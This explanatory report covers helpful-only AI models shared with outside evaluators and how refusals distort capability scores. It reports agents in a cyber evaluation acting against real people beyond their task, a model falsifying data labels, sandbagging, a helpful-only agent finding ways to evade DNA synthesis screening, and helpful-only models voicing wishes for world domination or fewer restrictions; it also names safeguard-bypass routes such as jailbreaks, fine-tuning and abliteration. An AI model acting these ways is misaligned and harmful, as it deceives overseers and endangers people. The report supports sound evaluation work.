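# Sharing AI models without safety training with outside evaluators

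## What a helpful-only model is and who tests it

Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI gave two versions of the model to each of two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to test for hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, one version was representative of the model to be released and the other refused cybersecurity tasks less often.

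Developers train their models to refuse requests for dangerous help, so a tester whose request is refused learns little about whether the model could have fulfilled it. Some developers therefore prepare a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, commonly called a helpful-only model. Some testers call it "railfree", and UK AISI contrasts it with the "Helpful, Honest and Harmless" version that the public receives. A helpful-only model would help a criminal as readily as a tester, so it matters who receives it and on what terms.

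### The layers between a user and the model's abilities

A commercial model reaches its users through several layers, which developers add at different stages and can to some extent remove separately.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing and code. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage, but the resulting model can only continue a document and does not reliably answer questions. Instruction training turns it into an assistant by rewarding it for doing what users ask, using tools and, in recent models, reasoning through a problem before answering. Safety training teaches it to decline some requests or answer them only in general terms. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse requests that would clearly enable harmful or unauthorised actions, such as deploying malware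 or stealing login credentials.

These three stages all change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The other layers work outside the model and don't change its weights. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's conversation. OpenAI uses one in ChatGPT to tell the model when it must ask for confirmation before acting on a user's behalf. Filters, also called classifiers, are separate programs that check prompts or answers and block some of them. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used a fast filter to find conversations about cybersecurity and pass them to a slower model, which classified each answer by threat type and blocked those in the high-risk categories.

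The outermost layer is account monitoring. When an account's activity crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may send it for automated and sometimes human review, and may then restrict or ban the account.

By September 2026 the safeguards included another filter, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reads patterns in the model's internal activity while it is writing and pauses the answer if harmful content seems likely to follow. OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary for refusals, which the company can switch on for accounts that look risky. The layers are therefore not perfectly separate, because the account monitoring here relies on behavior the model learned in safety training.

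An outside evaluator is anyone who tests a model they did not build. A developer can switch off a filter for a single evaluator's account because the filter is separate from the model's weights. But a model without safety training has different weights, so the developer has to produce, store and guard it as a separate model.

### Four versions that are easily confused

Accounts of outside testing use "safeguards removed" to describe several different kinds of model. The table compares them with the released model, the version that customers use.

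| Version | Instruction training | Safety training | Filters | Typical response to a harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | None | None | Continues the text, sometimes usefully |
| Helpful-only model | Full | None, or removed | Usually off | Attempts the task |
| Reduced-refusal checkpoint | Full | Weakened, often in one field | Varies | Attempts more of the task, may still refuse |
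| Released model with filters off | Full | Full | Off | Often refuses |
| Released model as sold | Full | Full | On | Refuses, or a filter blocks the answer |

A base model has only been pretrained. It has not learned to refuse requests, which helps when testing for dangerous abilities, but it has not learned to carry them out either. It may therefore score low on a test only because it did not respond to the questions with answers.

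A helpful-only model solves that problem, but it still cannot recall material that the developer kept out of its training data. OpenAI, for example, uses classifiers to filter out some harmful material.

Sources also differ on whether "helpful-only" means that the filters are off. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, defines the term in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* as a model that shows no learned refusals and runs without system-level guardrails. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists access to a helpful-only model and access with filters switched off as two distinct forms. The second usage is safer because a developer could serve a helpful-only model behind an active filter, and the tester would then still get blocked answers.

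A released model can still refuse requests with its filters off, though this is the version most easily mistaken for a helpful-only model. Between 2 and 9 April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 (copies of the model saved at particular points in its training) with the biological content filters disabled. OpenAI reports that the checkpoints still refused often enough to limit what SecureBio could conclude from one of its tests. Those refusals came from the weights, so disabling the filters could not remove them.

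A reduced-refusal checkpoint falls somewhere between the released model and the helpful-only one, but where it falls isn't clear from the name. OpenAI didn't say how far it had lowered refusals in the checkpoints it lent to UK AISI and CAISI. CAISI's cybersecurity experts did part of their work with the launch version and switched to the other checkpoint when they met a refusal, which suggests that it was useful for tasks the launch version wouldn't do. OpenAI appears to distinguish reduced-refusal checkpoints from helpful-only models. It reports that in biology tests, CAISI used a GPT-5.5 checkpoint "with reduced refusals" and compared the results with those from a "helpful-only" version of the older GPT-5.

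Even so, developers don't use these labels strictly. OpenAI called one of the Astra versions that SecureBio received "bio-railfree (helpful-only)". If the prefix "bio" means that OpenAI removed refusals entirely, but only in biology, the model was closer to a reduced-refusal checkpoint than to a helpful-only model. Anyone comparing results across developers needs to know what each developer removed, and in which fields, before relying on the label.

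Trusted-access programmes also cause confusion. They give vetted customers, such as companies that defend computer networks, a model with some safeguards lifted for their work. These programmes are not evaluations, and the customers do not get a helpful-only model. Under OpenAI's Daybreak Blue configuration for defenders, Astra completed 92% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit (working code that shows a security flaw is real), compared with 2.4% without the configuration. With the same configuration, it fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests, many of which the programme is not meant to allow.

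### Capability, safeguard and propensity tests

Which of these versions an evaluator needs depends on what it is trying to find out.

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try hard to get its best performance. The UK AI Security Institute describes several ways of doing this in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It asks a model large sets of questions and grades the answers automatically. It also gives the model tools and sets it tasks such as "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a target computer system. Specialists probe the model in open-ended sessions, and the institute runs studies comparing people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

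All of these call for a helpful-only model, or a checkpoint that refuses less in the field under test, because the aim is to learn what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. UK AISI asks for both a helpful-only version and the version intended for release, along with the ability to turn the safeguards on and off. With both versions, it can estimate how dangerous the underlying abilities are and judge whether the safeguards are adequate to them. Developers follow similar reasoning in their own tests. When OpenAI tested whether Astra could help an expert design a new biological threat, it ran a helpful-only version as well as the ordinary one, because it had trained the ordinary one to refuse much of that work.

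A safeguard test checks whether a model's protections hold against someone trying to get around them. A helpful-only model is no use for this because it lacks the protections being tested. The evaluator needs the released model with every layer of protection in place and correctly configured. UK AISI found a way past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and OpenAI changed them in response. But the version OpenAI then supplied was misconfigured, so UK AISI could not confirm whether the final safeguards worked.

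A good safeguard test should also check that the protections don't block ordinary users' harmless requests. In SecureBio's test of Astra, the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones. For this kind of testing, more information about the existing protections helps evaluators more than weaker protections would. The private firms that attacked Astra's safeguards used a special testing interface that showed which stage of the defences had stopped each attempt.

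Propensity tests examine what a model tends to do without being told to, such as whether it deceives users or oversteps its instructions when it has the opportunity. The evaluator needs a version as close as possible to the released one, because safety training shapes these tendencies and a helpful-only model may well behave differently. Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems, tested a near-final version of Astra in six simulated settings. In one, a research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

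Besides the model itself, Apollo needed access to the model's written reasoning, which it had for two of the three days of testing. At one high-effort setting, 41.1% of samples included a remark that the model might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not strong evidence in either direction, because the test was short and such remarks were frequent. Changing the model's refusals would not have solved either problem.

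A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms in a test, would get a low capability score because of its propensities, not a lack of ability. Removing its refusals does not rule this out, so a helpful-only model gives a better estimate of what a model can do, but not a guaranteed upper limit.

### The main outside evaluators

Two of the six evaluators that appear most often in this field are government bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has tested advanced models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart, CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, works with other parts of the US government on tests related to national security. State evaluators can draw on knowledge of threats that private ones lack, which is one of UK AISI's arguments for its own role.

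In August 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task, and it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening its controls on internet access and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Separately, the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the institute. It has since dropped that request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

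The other four are private organisations, each with a speciality:

- METR, a non-profit, measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own.
- Apollo Research looks for deception, sabotage and what it calls scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend.
- SecureBio, also a non-profit, writes and runs tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skills.
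- Irregular, a security company, tests whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

### Querying a model and holding its weights

When a developer "shares" a helpful-only model with one of these evaluators, it usually keeps the model on its own servers and lets the evaluator send prompts and receive answers over the internet through an interface called an API. Paying customers use the same general kind of API, but for evaluators the developer may connect it to a different checkpoint, switch off the filters or reveal the model's reasoning.

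Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator can query the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some access to the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word, or permission to fine-tune it, which means training it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access lets the evaluator see all of the model's internal activity and change it. They place helpful-only models in the black-box category, along with models that have their filters switched off.

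That classification is based on depth of access, meaning how much of the model's workings an evaluator can see and alter, rather than on how sensitive the model is. A helpful-only model can be as opaque as the released one, and a researcher could have white-box access to a model with all of its safety training intact. Fine-tuning access can overlap with helpful-only access, since an evaluator who is free to train a model on any data may be able to train its refusals away. UK AISI asks for both fine-tuning access and a helpful-only version.

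A developer can allow even white-box study without giving up the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can work through an API that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or on the developer's premises. An evaluator with query access can use a helpful-only model only for as long and as fast as the developer allows. But someone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model indefinitely, without filters or monitoring, and can pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it.

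## How refusals distort capability tests

An evaluator who asks a released model dangerous questions gets a mixture of right answers, wrong answers and refusals. The evaluator has to decide how to score the refusals before drawing any conclusion about what the model can do.

### The arithmetic of a refused question

Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of the questions in a test and answers a share *a* of the rest correctly. If the evaluator marks every refusal as wrong, then:

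raw score = (1 − *r*) × *a*

The model might have got some of the refused questions right if it had tried. Call that unknown share *b*. The model's capability on the test, meaning the score it would get if it attempted everything, is:

capability = (1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* × *b*

Since *b* can be anything from 0 to 1, the capability lies somewhere between the raw score and the raw score plus *r*.

If a model refuses 40 of the 100 questions on a test and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly, its raw score is 45%, but its score on the questions it answered is 75% (45 out of 60). If it knew the answers to all 40 questions it refused, it could have scored 85%. A reader who sees only one of these figures cannot work out the others without knowing the refusal rate.

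Evaluators sometimes report the score on answered questions as "refusal-corrected". This score is a fair estimate of capability only if the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, and there is little reason to expect that. Models tend to refuse the questions that look most dangerous, which may be harder or easier than the others.

SecureBio's April 2026 results for GPT-5.5 show the problem. On its test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost nothing. Only two models had higher refusal-corrected scores. GPT-5.4 had refused 35% of the test, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had refused over 90%, so Opus 4's corrected score rests on fewer than a tenth of the questions. Counting its refusals as wrong would put its score below 10%, and counting them as right would put it above 90%, so the test gives almost no basis for ranking it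 against GPT-5.5. SecureBio flags such results on its charts.

Developers usually compare a score with a threshold above which they treat the model as dangerous. The range then matters only if the threshold falls inside it. In the 100-question example, the raw score already exceeds a threshold of 40%, and the model would fall short of 90% even if it had correctly answered every question it refused. If the threshold is between 45% and 85%, the evaluator can't tell whether the model would exceed it.

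A helpful-only model attempts the 40 refused questions too, so the evaluator can measure *b* instead of guessing it. If the model gets 68 of the 100 questions right, the estimate is 68%, with a sampling error of about nine points either way. This assumes that removing its refusals did not change the model's other abilities.

### Refusals in long tasks

The formula treats a test as a set of separate questions. It fits less well when a model works as an agent, using tools to complete a multi-step task, because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the model refuses at step 2 of 10, the evaluator learns nothing about its ability on steps 2 to 10.

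Even a low refusal rate can disrupt long tasks. If a model refused 5% of steps at random, it would get through a 20-step task without refusing only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Real refusals are not random, since some steps look much more dangerous than others, but evaluators should still expect refusals to interrupt a larger share of long tasks than of short questions.

Refusals also make it harder to put an upper bound on the result. Suppose a model completes the first step of a ten-step task and refuses the second. If the evaluator gives it credit for the refused step, its score rises from one out of ten to two, although it might have been able to finish the task. For a true upper bound, the evaluator has to assume that the model would have completed all the later steps as well, which gives ten out of ten and is too loose a bound to be useful.

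When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol in a protein-design workflow, the version representing the launch model matched or beat every other model on the tasks it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning steps. Its results on the other tasks therefore don't show whether it could have run the workflow by itself.

In another test, the agent had to design genetic sequences that get past the screening tools of companies that sell synthetic DNA. The launch candidate refused outright, while the helpful-only version set a new high score. On the large majority of attempts, the helpful-only version found a known method that evaded a commercial screening algorithm. An evaluator with only the launch candidate would have missed this ability because of the refusals. SecureBio also notes that the method would be inconvenient for a malicious actor to carry out, so the ability's practical danger is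 uncertain.

### Counting refusals as successes

A developer without a helpful-only run can still report the top of the range of possible scores by counting refusals as correct answers. OpenAI does this in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, using detection tools it calls probes to identify refusals. It describes the result as a "conservative upper bound" on performance.

OpenAI applied the method to four tests of whether Astra could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. For three of the tests, it set the threshold at roughly the level that the best fifth of human experts reach. For the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge that people normally pick up only by working in a laboratory, it used the score that experts' most common answers would earn.

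| Test | Raw score | Refusals counted as successes | Threshold | Where the range lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% | Above |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab protocols) | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% | Below |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% | On both sides |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% | Above |

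In three of the four tests, refusals made no difference to the conclusion. Astra was above the threshold on two of them even with refusals marked wrong, and below it on ProtocolQA even with refusals marked right. The method is most useful in cases like ProtocolQA, because it shows that the detected refusals cannot explain why the model scored below the threshold.

On the 60-question tacit knowledge test, however, refusals could have changed the result. The gap between the two scores equals 16 questions. If the refused questions earned nothing in the raw score, Astra got 38 right and 6 wrong and declined to answer 16 fully. It needed 48 to reach the threshold, so it would have had to answer at least 10 of those 16 correctly. It got 86% of the other questions right, which makes this likely unless the refused questions were much harder. OpenAI treated the test as passed and classed Astra as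 "High" in biological capability, the level at which its rules call for strong safeguards. That was the cautious choice, but it assumed that Astra could have answered enough of the refused questions, which a helpful-only run could have checked.

The upper bound also depends on the evaluator recognising every refusal. In the earlier example, suppose the evaluator detects only 30 of the 40 refusals and marks the other 10 as wrong answers. The calculated upper bound then falls from 85% to 75%, which is too low for a model that could answer 80% of the questions correctly.

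Such mistakes are easy to make because models don't always refuse openly. OpenAI trains its models to give what it calls safe completions, which respond to a request but may not fully answer it. On the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI counted both refusals and safe completions as successes, but its general description of the method mentions only refusals.

Three biologists at SecureBio spent about 22 hours in conversation with the GPT-5.5 checkpoints and often received answers that moved the discussion to general concepts and withheld practical details. One reply began, "I'll keep this at an ethics, policy, and risk-assessment level." An expert reading the conversation can see that the model is withholding details, but a grader comparing the answer with a list of required facts may only find it incomplete.

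SecureBio also found that GPT-5.5 sometimes said it could not help, proposed a safer alternative, and then partly or wholly completed the original task anyway. On one protein-design task, it said it was refusing in every run yet still earned points. Leaving out runs with refusals would leave no data for that task, while the raw score reflects some of the model's ability but still understates it. Counting those runs as full successes would give a valid but uninformative upper bound.

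Refusals also distort comparisons between models. Astra refused more often on some of these tests than earlier OpenAI models did, which raised its adjusted scores regardless of any difference in biology knowledge. OpenAI attributes most of the "very large jump" in some reported scores to safety training. An outsider tracking the adjusted scores over time could mistake a model that refuses more often for a more capable one.

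The method also does not catch sandbagging, because a deliberately wrong answer is not a refusal. The bound applies only to OpenAI's test setup. The company says that better prompting, further fine-tuning or longer runs could reveal abilities that its evaluations missed.

### How large the gap can be

Anthropic has published an unusually clear comparison of helpful-only and fully trained models, from a test of whether a model can run a deceptive political influence campaign on social media.

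Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners in April, describes the first version of the test. Anthropic gave the model tools to operate accounts on simulated social media platforms, where moderators and opposing users got in its way. In one scenario, a user told the model to run a fake grassroots campaign to discourage a particular candidate's supporters from voting. In the other, the model had to find divisions within a country's population and inflame them with emotional messages tailored to different groups. Each scenario had 70 success criteria, and the score was the average share it met.

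The helpful-only version of Mythos Preview met 59.5% of the criteria in the voter-suppression scenario and 42.1% in the polarisation scenario. When Anthropic gave the same scenarios to fully trained models, they scored near 0%, generally because they refused at the start.

Anthropic revised the test during the summer. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports results from a longer simulated campaign lasting several weeks. The model could create or acquire accounts, post from them and track how its messages performed, while the platforms banned accounts and limited its activity. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels, which differed in the number of fake personas, the platforms and the length of the campaign. It reported the median score out of 32 at the hardest level.

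| Model | Voter suppression, helpful-only | Polarisation, helpful-only | Fully trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First version of the test, April 2026* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% | Near 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% | Near 0% |
| *Revised test, September 2026* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 of 32 | 22.0 of 32 | Refused |
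| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 of 32 | 23.5 of 32 | Refused |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 of 32 | 26.0 of 32 | Refused |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 | Refused |

The scores from the two versions of the test are not comparable. Within each version, though, the helpful-only models differ considerably, while the fully trained models look the same. If Anthropic had tested only the fully trained models and counted refusals as successes, the range for each would have been about 0% to 100%.

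The helpful-only results also changed Anthropic's assessment. Its rules define Tier 2 manipulation risk as the level at which a model can run such operations from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight and can build and exploit personal trust. After testing Claude Opus 5 in July, Anthropic said the helpful-only version remained well below the ability needed to run an autonomous operation. By September, the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2. The fully trained models refused on both occasions, so testing them alone would not have revealed the change.

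Even so, Anthropic classed the September result as inconclusive. Mythos 5.1 scored at or near the test's maximum, and Claude models simulated the people it was trying to influence. High scores against simulated targets don't establish that a campaign would change real people's beliefs. Using a helpful-only model removes the uncertainty caused by refusals, but it doesn't make the test more realistic.

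A smaller uncertainty is whether the model still refused some requests. Anthropic calls it "helpful-only" but says it had "reduced harmlessness training", which could mean that it had some of this training rather than none. If it did still refuse, the scores understate what it could do.

Refusals can also distort tests that have nothing to do with weapons or manipulation. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's filters blocked many ordinary science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), from the newsletter The Batch, describes how this affected outside testers. One of them, Vals AI, tested the model on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18%, the second highest on Vals AI's ranking, when a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked questions. When Vals AI marked those questions wrong instead, the score was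 55.56% and Fable 5 fell to 94th place.

Neither figure measures what Fable 5 could do. The lower one leaves out the blocked questions Fable 5 would have got right, and the higher one includes another model's answers. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long agent tasks, the switch to the weaker model could happen partway through a task, and the software recorded it in a separate log. Testers who didn't check that log could credit Fable 5 with the weaker model's work. Anthropic could have avoided this by switching the filters off for testers, without making a helpful-only model.

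The same filters made little difference to Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index, which covers a broad set of tasks. The model scored 75.14% when the weaker model answered the questions it refused, and 74.92% when refusals were marked wrong.

OpenAI found similarly small differences between the ordinary and helpful-only versions of Astra in its tests of expert-level threat design, which used safer stand-ins for the real work. In one test, the model predicted how well certain bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of different mammals, and its answers were checked against unpublished laboratory results. The ordinary version scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45, both below the threshold of 0.75. Another test asked how small changes affect the function of a human protein. The ordinary version did slightly better on it, scoring 0.40 to the helpful-only version's 0.35, both below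 the threshold of 0.60. OpenAI used the higher of the two results each time.

The gap therefore ranges from zero to the full scale, depending largely on how harmful the task looks. A helpful-only version adds little when a task looks like ordinary science and the safety-trained model attempts it. It matters most when the request is openly harmful, as in the influence campaigns, or when a refusal ends a long task early.

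### Reporting results before and after mitigation

A helpful-only model's high score on a capability test does not mean that the public can use that capability. The Batch makes a similar point about Fable 5, saying that a score taken without its filters would describe a model that ordinary users cannot access.

Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, want developers to report results from models before and after mitigation, much as UK AISI asks to test both versions. Their paper, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), uses "mitigation" for both safety training and filters, and defines a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing. If a developer teaches helpfulness and refusal at the same time, no such model exists at any stage of training, so the developer has to make a helpful-only version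 separately.

Testing before mitigation estimates the harm someone could do after getting past the safeguards by tricking the model with a carefully written prompt (a jailbreak), fine-tuning it until it stops refusing, or stealing the weights. Testing after mitigation estimates the harm possible through the product as sold, but this estimate is only a minimum because people keep finding new jailbreaks.

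Bowen and colleagues combine the results in a grid, which links each outcome to a decision about release:

| | Model refuses dangerous requests after mitigation | Model complies with dangerous requests after mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found before mitigation** | Probably safe to offer through an API or to publish the weights | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before building a more capable model |
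| **Dangerous capability found before mitigation** | May be safe behind a restricted API, if the developer protects the weights and limits fine-tuning | Unsafe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

The left-hand column shows why refusals alone are poor evidence of safety. Two models can refuse equally well but need very different treatment because only one would be harmless if its safeguards failed. A developer that tested only the finished products could not tell them apart. The top row shows that a developer testing only for capability might not notice that its safeguards were weak until it had built a model that needed them.

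The paper illustrates the grid with four models that are now well out of date: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers had no access to pre-mitigation versions, so they estimated capability by giving the released models about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, a test of weapons-related chemistry knowledge. The questions are mild enough that the models almost never refused. To measure compliance, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that a weapon-maker might send, and kept the 39 that a safety classifier rated unsafe.

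The two OpenAI models scored 70–75% on the multiple-choice questions, Claude 55% and Gemini 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while the other three complied with 10–15%. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, sets the thresholds at 60% accuracy and 20% compliance. This puts GPT-4o in the most worrying cell of the grid and o1 in the cell for capable models that refuse. The researchers call both thresholds arbitrary. In the paper they also try an accuracy threshold of 80%, and with that threshold none of the four models counts as dangerous.

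The exercise shows how to use the grid but is weak evidence about the models. Answering mild multiple-choice questions is quite different from helping to make a weapon, and Bowen and colleagues treat the scores as a lower bound on capability. With only 39 dangerous requests, a compliance rate of 10–15% is about four to six answers. They found some support for their substitute test in Meta's Llama 3 models, whose weights are public. After fine-tuning, those models refused far less but kept their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

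The paper also answers several objections, including that a developer needs only one convincing argument that its model is safe. On this view, it is enough to show either that the model cannot do anything dangerous or that it reliably refuses to. Bowen and colleagues reply that tests should also help developers and governments prepare for later models and for failures of the safeguards. This reply is more persuasive for models that refuse than for models that lack dangerous abilities. Without a capability test, a danger already present in a model that refuses goes unmeasured, whereas the main loss from not testing an incapable model's refusals is less warning about its successors.

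Another objection is that capability tests miss abilities that better prompting or tools would reveal. Bowen and colleagues accept this and recommend treating the results as minimums and adding a safety margin. They also acknowledge that their proposal addresses misuse by people and offers little protection against a model that deceives its testers.

Vague labels make either kind of result hard to interpret. Meta said it had run some cybersecurity tests of Llama 3.1 "without guardrails", but Bowen and colleagues point out that the models still refused repeatedly. Under STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, developers should name the exact model version and the safeguards that were active. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with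 that standard and found that none gave full details of how the developer had tried to get the model's best performance. Without those details and the refusal rate, an outsider cannot tell whether a low score reflects lack of ability, too little effort by the testers or refusals.

The remaining objection is that a developer that makes a helpful-only model especially for testing creates something worth stealing that would not otherwise exist. Bowen and colleagues respond briefly that strong security and restricted access can address this risk. They still want the law to require developers to give government safety agencies access to pre-mitigation models, under strict security and confidentiality rules, so that the agencies can check the companies' claims themselves.

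## How the variants are made and how well they represent the released model

A helpful-only model's score is a good guide to the released model's abilities only if the two versions differ in little besides their refusals. How much they differ depends on how the developer made the helpful-only version, and developers publish few details about this. Broadly, a developer can keep a copy of the model from before safety training, train a parallel version without it, or weaken a safety-trained model's refusals.

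### Production routes

Keeping an early copy of the model requires little more than storage, but the copy lacks everything the developer taught the model afterwards. If the developer mixed safety training with training in reasoning and tool use, the copy may be weaker at long tasks, write in a rougher style, or format its tool requests in a way the test software can't read.

An early copy may also refuse requests. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tested safety measures introduced at different points in pretraining and found that starting earlier left models more willing to answer harmless requests. This gives developers a reason to start early, and if they do, no fully pretrained copy of the model predates its safety training. Models can also refuse when the later stages of training include no such measures. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only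 Fine-tuning*, Khursheed, Sosis and Roger taught several open base models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics conversations, and some of the resulting models still often refused harmful requests.

Training a parallel version costs the most. The developer starts from the same pretrained model and repeats the later training without the refusal examples, and must do this again for each new model. This method should produce the closest match in skill, because both versions learn from the same reasoning and tool-use material. Their styles may match less closely, since safety examples also teach a model when to question a user or add a warning.

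A developer can weaken a model's refusals with only a short extra training run, starting from the skills the model already has. The developer can also limit this training to one field, so OpenAI may plausibly use it to make the reduced-refusal checkpoints it lends for cyber tests, although it has not described its method. A related technique, abliteration, edits the weights directly to suppress an internal pattern associated with refusing.

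There is little evidence on how much such changes reduce a model's skill, and it is mixed. *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* (2025) compared several ways of adjusting when a small Llama 3.1 model refuses requests. Every fine-tuning method significantly lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But those methods aimed to make refusals more accurate, not to remove them, and the paper promotes an alternative that needs no retraining. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models to refuse less, the models kept their accuracy on chemistry questions. A loss of skill is therefore avoidable, but an evaluator can't assume that a particular developer avoided it.

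Developers don't always make clear how they made a variant. Anthropic says the harmlessness safeguards in its helpful-only variants were "trained away", which suggests further training. It later described the models in the influence-campaign test as having "reduced harmlessness training", which would fit a version trained in parallel equally well.

### Anthropic's parallel snapshots

Anthropic saves snapshots of a model throughout training and tests several of them. For Claude Opus 4.6, it tested multiple helpful-only snapshots, multiple snapshots with broad safety training, and the final release candidate.

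Anthropic doesn't run every test on every version of a model. In June 2026 it tested Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer filters, and chose the version for each test based on whether the test was likely to provoke refusals. It used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for automated tests on known biological weapons, for probing by experts, and for trials of how much the model helped people plan an attack. It used the final, safety-trained model for tasks that look like ordinary science, such as predicting how genetic sequences behave, and for an exercise in which biologists designed a way to protect rice from an engineered fungus.

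Anthropic's specialists use their judgement to combine the results, considering what the release candidates can do and how abilities changed during training. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer then decides what the findings mean for its risk assessment.

When a helpful-only snapshot is older than the released model, looking at the trend gives some idea of what the later training added. But Anthropic did not directly compare the helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5 with the final model. It said only that it expected their risk-relevant abilities to be "broadly similar". The lack of a direct comparison matters less for Anthropic's conclusion on novel biological weapons, which relied heavily on tests of the final model, than for its conclusion on known ones.

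The testing of Mythos 5.1 in September shows why a direct comparison would help. Experts again used an earlier helpful-only snapshot. They found that it presented optimistic plans, dismissed practical obstacles until challenged, and gave yields and doses that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic saw some of these faults in the ordinary version too, but said they "may be more pronounced" in the helpful-only version. Biology experts who had tested both generations rated Mythos 5.1 as no more useful than Mythos 5, and in some cases less useful, although Anthropic considers it the more capable model in general. A handicap in the helpful-only version might explain part of that result. Without matched scores for the two versions, an outsider can't tell such a handicap from a real lack of progress in biology.

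Anthropic's September system card is also inconsistent about which version Anthropic tested. One passage says all the evaluations in the risk section used the final snapshot, but a later passage in the same section attributes several scores to the earlier helpful-only snapshot.

### Side effects of helpful-only training

Khursheed and colleagues, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program and MATS, a research training programme, conducted the most detailed public study of what else changes when a model stops refusing. They examined five existing helpful-only models. Three were versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two were based on Qwen, a Chinese family of models with public weights: Jinx 32B, a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B, and an abliterated version of Qwen3.5.

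| Behaviour | Helpful-only models that showed it |
|---|---|
| Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Jinx, abliterated Qwen; more rarely Sonnet 4 |
| Refusing some harmful requests | Sonnet 4.5, and to some extent Opus 4.5 |
| Disowning a harmful answer when asked about it afterwards | Jinx, Sonnet 4.5 |
| Supporting a user's delusions | Jinx, abliterated Qwen, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 |
| Underperforming on purpose more than the ordinary version | Opus 4.5 |
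| Helping with harmful requests despite a system prompt to refuse them | Most of the five |

The misalignment varied greatly in severity. Jinx's outputs included suggestions that users commit crimes and wishes for world domination. The wishes in Sonnet 4's outputs were mostly for fewer restrictions so that it could assist users better. Such wishes are a natural extension of training against refusals, but they could be dangerous in a very capable model.

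The Qwen results show that a model can stop refusing without becoming more informative. On questions that the Chinese government considers sensitive, the ordinary Qwen3.5 gave the Communist Party's position 72.5% of the time and refused 21% of the time, for a total of 93.5%. The abliterated version never refused in this way, but it gave the party line 96.5% of the time. An evaluator who measured only refusals would have concluded that abliteration had worked completely.

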